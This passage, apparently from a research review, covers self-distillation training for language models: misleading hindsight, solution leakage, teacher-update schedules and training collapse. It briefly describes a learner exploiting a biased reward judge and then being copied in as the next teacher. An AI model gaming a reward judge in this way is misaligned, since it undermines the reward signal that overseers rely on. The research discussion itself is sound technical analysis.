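Incorrect conditioning is a bigger problem. A real self-teacher's reaction is only a language model's estimate of what the feedback implies. Suppose a misleading feature of the feedback makes the self-teacher multiply the odds of the better action by 2/3 each round instead of 2. The learner's probability of choosing that action then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.308 and 0.229, and its success rate falls toward 40%. The loss contains no reward that could correct this.

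In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that false hindsight can erase the benefit of self-distillation. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The self-teacher saw the search queries from a group of attempts at the same question, each attempt labeled correct or incorrect. The learner was trained to match the self-teacher's predictions only on the words of the queries, and GRPO supplied the rest of the training signal. The model's exact-match accuracy averaged 42.8% over seven tests, compared with 40.5% for a similar method without self-distillation. Removing the labels lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while shuffling them at random lowered it by 2.3 points, as much as self-distillation had added.

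### Copying the solution

The ideal teacher estimates what the learner did in the attempts that succeeded. A self-teacher with a solution in its prompt predicts what a model would write if it already had the solution, and the two can be very different.

In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that learners can get worse when taught by a copy of themselves that has seen a successful outcome. Their agents handled customer-service requests and shopped on WebShop. At every turn, the self-teacher saw a complete successful transcript of the same task, produced by another model. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, success fell from 27.2% to 22.5% on retail requests and from 21.8% to 17.4% on WebShop. A larger learner also got worse on every benchmark. When the self-teacher saw only the environment's response to the current action,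 the smaller learner's success rose to 30.4% on retail requests and 37.5% on WebShop, so token-by-token training wasn't harmful in itself.

Liu and colleagues think that the self-teacher rewarded actions for matching the transcript, even when they didn't suit the learner's situation. For example, an order number in the transcript may never have come up in the learner's conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the demonstrations also came from a different model, whose style may have contributed to the harm. Each result comes from a single run, though the decline appeared in all six combinations of benchmark and model size.

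The search agents had a similar problem. When Ma and colleagues let the self-teacher see the documents and reasoning that followed each query, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, to slightly below that of the method without self-distillation. The documents often contained the answer, so the self-teacher favored skipping the search. The learner would then search less, even though it did not have those documents.

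### Grading an answer with the answer in view

A self-teacher can also become overconfident if its prompt contains the answer it is grading, because it then assigns that answer a high probability whether or not it is good. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by adding the learner's attempt to the self-teacher's prompt, alongside the error output and a successful solution where one existed. When the self-teacher wrote new answers before training, 30% produced the same output as the original attempt, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out of the prompt. After 60 steps of training, the learner's accuracy was 44.5% with the attempt included and 48.3% without it. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.23 with the attempt and 0.38 without it, so the learner explored less when the attempt was included.

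In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback in a method that takes its hints from the learner's own attempts. Letting an attempt serve as its own hint lowered average accuracy from 78.4% to 76.8% on competition math and from 68.2% to 63.7% on logic puzzles.

### Losing the reasoning that finds the answer

Suppose a learner can either guess among four options or work the problem out, and working it out succeeds 90% of the time. Conditioning correctly on success raises the odds of working it out over guessing by a factor of 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. But a self-teacher with the answer in its prompt can state it without working it out, so it may favor answering directly. Training then pushes the learner to answer directly, even though it lacks the information that makes the teacher's direct answer reliable.

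Pan and colleagues measured how much a self-teacher's predictions on math problems shift when its prompt includes a correct solution. The average shift was 0.263 for words of style and structure, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. All four earlier self-distillation methods they tested on math shortened the learner's answers during training. Hübotter and colleagues' method lowered the math accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 51.9% to 48.9%, while GRPO raised it to 55.1%.

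These results seem to contradict the finding that shorter answers were also more accurate, but the tasks and hints were different. Hübotter and colleagues' long GRPO answers contained a lot of repetition, and in one answer the model wrote that it was going in circles. Pan and colleagues trained models that reason at length before answering, on problems where backtracking may be essential, and the self-teacher saw a full reference solution. Robert and Qader cite similar results from Kaur and colleagues, in which showing the self-teacher a solution lowered the accuracy of such reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

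Average accuracy can also rise while solutions become less varied. In another result cited by Robert and Qader, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation raised accuracy on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%. Correct conditioning wouldn't cause this by itself, because it leaves the balance between two equally successful approaches unchanged. According to the researchers, a randomly chosen successful attempt usually shows the most common approach, so the self-teacher makes that approach even more common. Measuring entropy would not have revealed the problem, because the self-distilled model had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO even though its solutions were less varied.

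### When to update the teacher

Several remedies control how the self-teacher's weights change. The two-action example shows what each remedy would do if the learner always had time to match its current teacher. The table gives the learner's eventual probability of taking the better action, starting from 0.5. "Misleading" means the feedback multiplies the odds of the better action by 2/3.

| Teacher's weights | Correct conditioning | Misleading conditioning |
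|---|---|---|
| Copied from the learner at fixed intervals | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 |
| Slow moving average of the learner's weights | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 |
| Anchored halfway between the starting model and the learner, in log odds | 0.8 | 0.308 |
| Frozen at the start | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| Copied only after success has risen by more than 5 points | 0.889 | 0.4 |

Averaging slows the learner but doesn't change where it ends up. Anchoring limits how far the learner can move in either direction. Only the last rule treats improvement and decline differently, because it depends on the success rate, which the loss does not include.

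When Hübotter and colleagues always gave the self-teacher the learner's latest weights, the best accuracy on the programming problems within 90 steps was 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, a slow average 49.3% and a teacher anchored to the starting model 50.6%. The last three are too close to rank with confidence from three runs each. Freezing also hurt accuracy much less than the two-action example suggests, probably because a frozen teacher still gets new feedback on every new answer.

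In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied how often the teacher should copy the learner over longer runs. They trained Qwen3-8B on a combination of ordinary reward and self-distillation. When the teacher copied the learner at every step, answers grew so long that the researchers stopped the run at step 16. Copying every second step left the model with 22.5% accuracy on chemistry questions after 100 steps. Copying every 50 steps gave 75.5%, the best result of any schedule at that point.

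They credit this result to the periods when the teacher stays frozen, but the evidence for that is mixed. Copying every 20 steps gave 62.9%, less than copying every three steps, though each schedule was run only once in this comparison. The size of the loss wasn't a useful warning of failure. The average gap between teacher and learner was 0.031 in the failing run that copied every second step, and 0.005 in the successful run that copied every 50 steps.

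The best schedule failed when training ran for 300 steps. In one chemistry run, accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the copy made at step 150, when the learner's predictions were unusually scattered. As the teacher, that copy reinforced the scatter, and once later copies had replaced it, there was no sound model to return to.

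Their remedy is to copy the learner only when at least 30 steps have passed since the last copy, recent reward has risen by more than 0.05 since then, and the longest recent answers are not too far above the average length. The table shows final accuracy over three runs per task.

| Teacher update | Chemistry | Biology | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every 50 steps | 0% | 0% | 6 of 6 |
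| Moving average | 71.1% | 47.1% | 0 of 6 |
| Copy only when the conditions hold | 80.5% | 48.2% | 0 of 6 |

In the original chemistry run, the conditional rule copied the learner into the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. Reward never again rose by the required amount, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps while accuracy kept improving. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218. Simply freezing the teacher also prevented collapse, but gave 72.5% with the starting model and 76.5% with a teacher frozen at step 100.

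The moving average avoided collapse, but in the original chemistry run the learner's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. This doesn't rule out averaging in general, because a slower average might drift much less over 300 steps. Guo and colleagues moved the teacher 4% of the way toward the learner at each step, so that its average age would match that of a teacher copied every 50 steps. Hübotter and colleagues moved theirs only 1% per step, and Liu and colleagues 0.1%.

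The conditional rule also depends on the reward being sound. In these tasks, a fixed answer key determined the reward. If a biased judge supplied it instead, a learner that had learned to exploit the judge would meet the reward condition and become the next teacher.

### Comparing a good hint with bad ones

A different kind of remedy changes what the self-teacher sees. Pan and colleagues give it a correct solution and, separately, several incorrect ones from the learner's own attempts. The prompt presents every solution as correct. The signal for a token is

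log(probability with the correct solution / average probability with incorrect solutions).

Suppose any solution, right or wrong, makes "Wait" half as likely. The ratio of the word's probability with the correct solution to its probability with incorrect ones is then 1. The logarithm of that ratio is 0, so training no longer discourages the word. If a digit has a probability of 0.6 with the correct solution and 0.1 with incorrect ones, it gets a strong positive signal of log 6, or about 1.8.

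Pan and colleagues use this contrast signal only to adjust the strength of GRPO's updates, never to reverse their direction. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method reached 78.4% on math and 68.2% on logic puzzles, compared with 77.0% and 63.1% for GRPO. When the contrast signal replaced GRPO's number, the results fell to 75.7% and 62.4%, below GRPO on both. The contrast removes some of the distortion, but training still needs the reward to set the direction of updates.

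The method also lacks one of self-distillation's advantages. It needs both a correct and an incorrect attempt at each problem, so the learner learns nothing from problems it always fails.

### Short diagnoses in place of full solutions

Liu and colleagues give the self-teacher a compressed form of hindsight. After an attempt ends, the model reads the whole transcript and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The self-teacher then grades each turn using that turn's diagnosis, the environment's immediate response and the final outcome, without seeing any later actions.

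In one case, an agent that should have asked for a customer's name made one up and used it to look up the account. The environment replied only that it had found no such user. A self-teacher given only this reply penalized the made-up name, while one given the diagnosis penalized the decision to look up the account. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

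The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 34.9% of retail requests and 68.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 33.2% and 65.0% with GRPO. The method used one attempt per task instead of eight, and about half the computing time on the retail requests. Its 1.7-point advantage on retail requests is small, given that GRPO's results varied by about a point between runs.

One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses and judged only 59% correct, with 9% partly correct, 17% incorrect and 15% useless. Training the model to imitate the corrected actions in the diagnoses gave only 29.1% on retail requests, so it helps to use a diagnosis as context rather than as a target. Unsystematic errors may also partly cancel out. A model that consistently misjudges the same kind of mistake would keep training itself toward the wrong behavior, and one that can't recognize a mistake even afterward couldn't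 learn from it.

### Which remedies researchers have compared fairly

Most of these papers fairly compare training with and without their own remedy. Pan and colleagues added the contrast to two earlier methods without changing anything else, and it raised average math accuracy by 1.0 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed only what the self-teacher saw. But these experiments don't show whether contrast works better than short diagnoses, or whether either would still help with a well-chosen update schedule.

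Robert and Qader found only one comparison of update schedules that gave the self-teacher the same kind of hint throughout. It was by Hübotter and colleagues, and it tested a single averaging rate. Robert and Qader set aside the work of Guo and colleagues because, by their account, its teacher was an older copy of the learner with no hint. A later version of the Guo paper specifies that the teacher sees a successful answer from the same group when one exists. Guo and colleagues' comparison is therefore more relevant than Robert and Qader suggest, though it too covers one kind of hint and one model.

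Comparisons between kinds of hint are also incomplete. Robert and Qader report that Kara and Ersoy compared a full reference solution with a critique that kept the learner's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. The critique did 5.3 points better but needed a separate critic model. Yu and colleagues tested five conditions, including no hint, and found that step-by-step hints did best and a bare final answer did worse than no hint, but their experiments used a stronger model to teach a weaker one. Robert and Qader found no study of self-distillation that compared final answers, full reasoning, plans, grading criteria and error feedback on the same models and tests.

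They recommend several runs per method, equal computing budgets, a control with random hints and at least one model from outside the Qwen family, because even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores. Ma and colleagues' shuffled labels come close to the random control, but their study and Liu and colleagues' used only Qwen models. Pan and colleagues, like Hübotter and colleagues, also tested Olmo, an open model unrelated to Qwen. On Olmo, contrast beat GRPO by 4.9 points on logic puzzles but by only 0.1 on math.

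Two of the experiments were also too short to show whether training had settled. Hübotter and colleagues compared their teachers over only 90 steps. Liu and colleagues' retail training lasted about 31 steps, during which their slow average moved the teacher only about 3% of the way toward the learner. Short runs can mislead, since the schedule that collapsed in all six long runs on chemistry and biology had looked like the best one at step 100.
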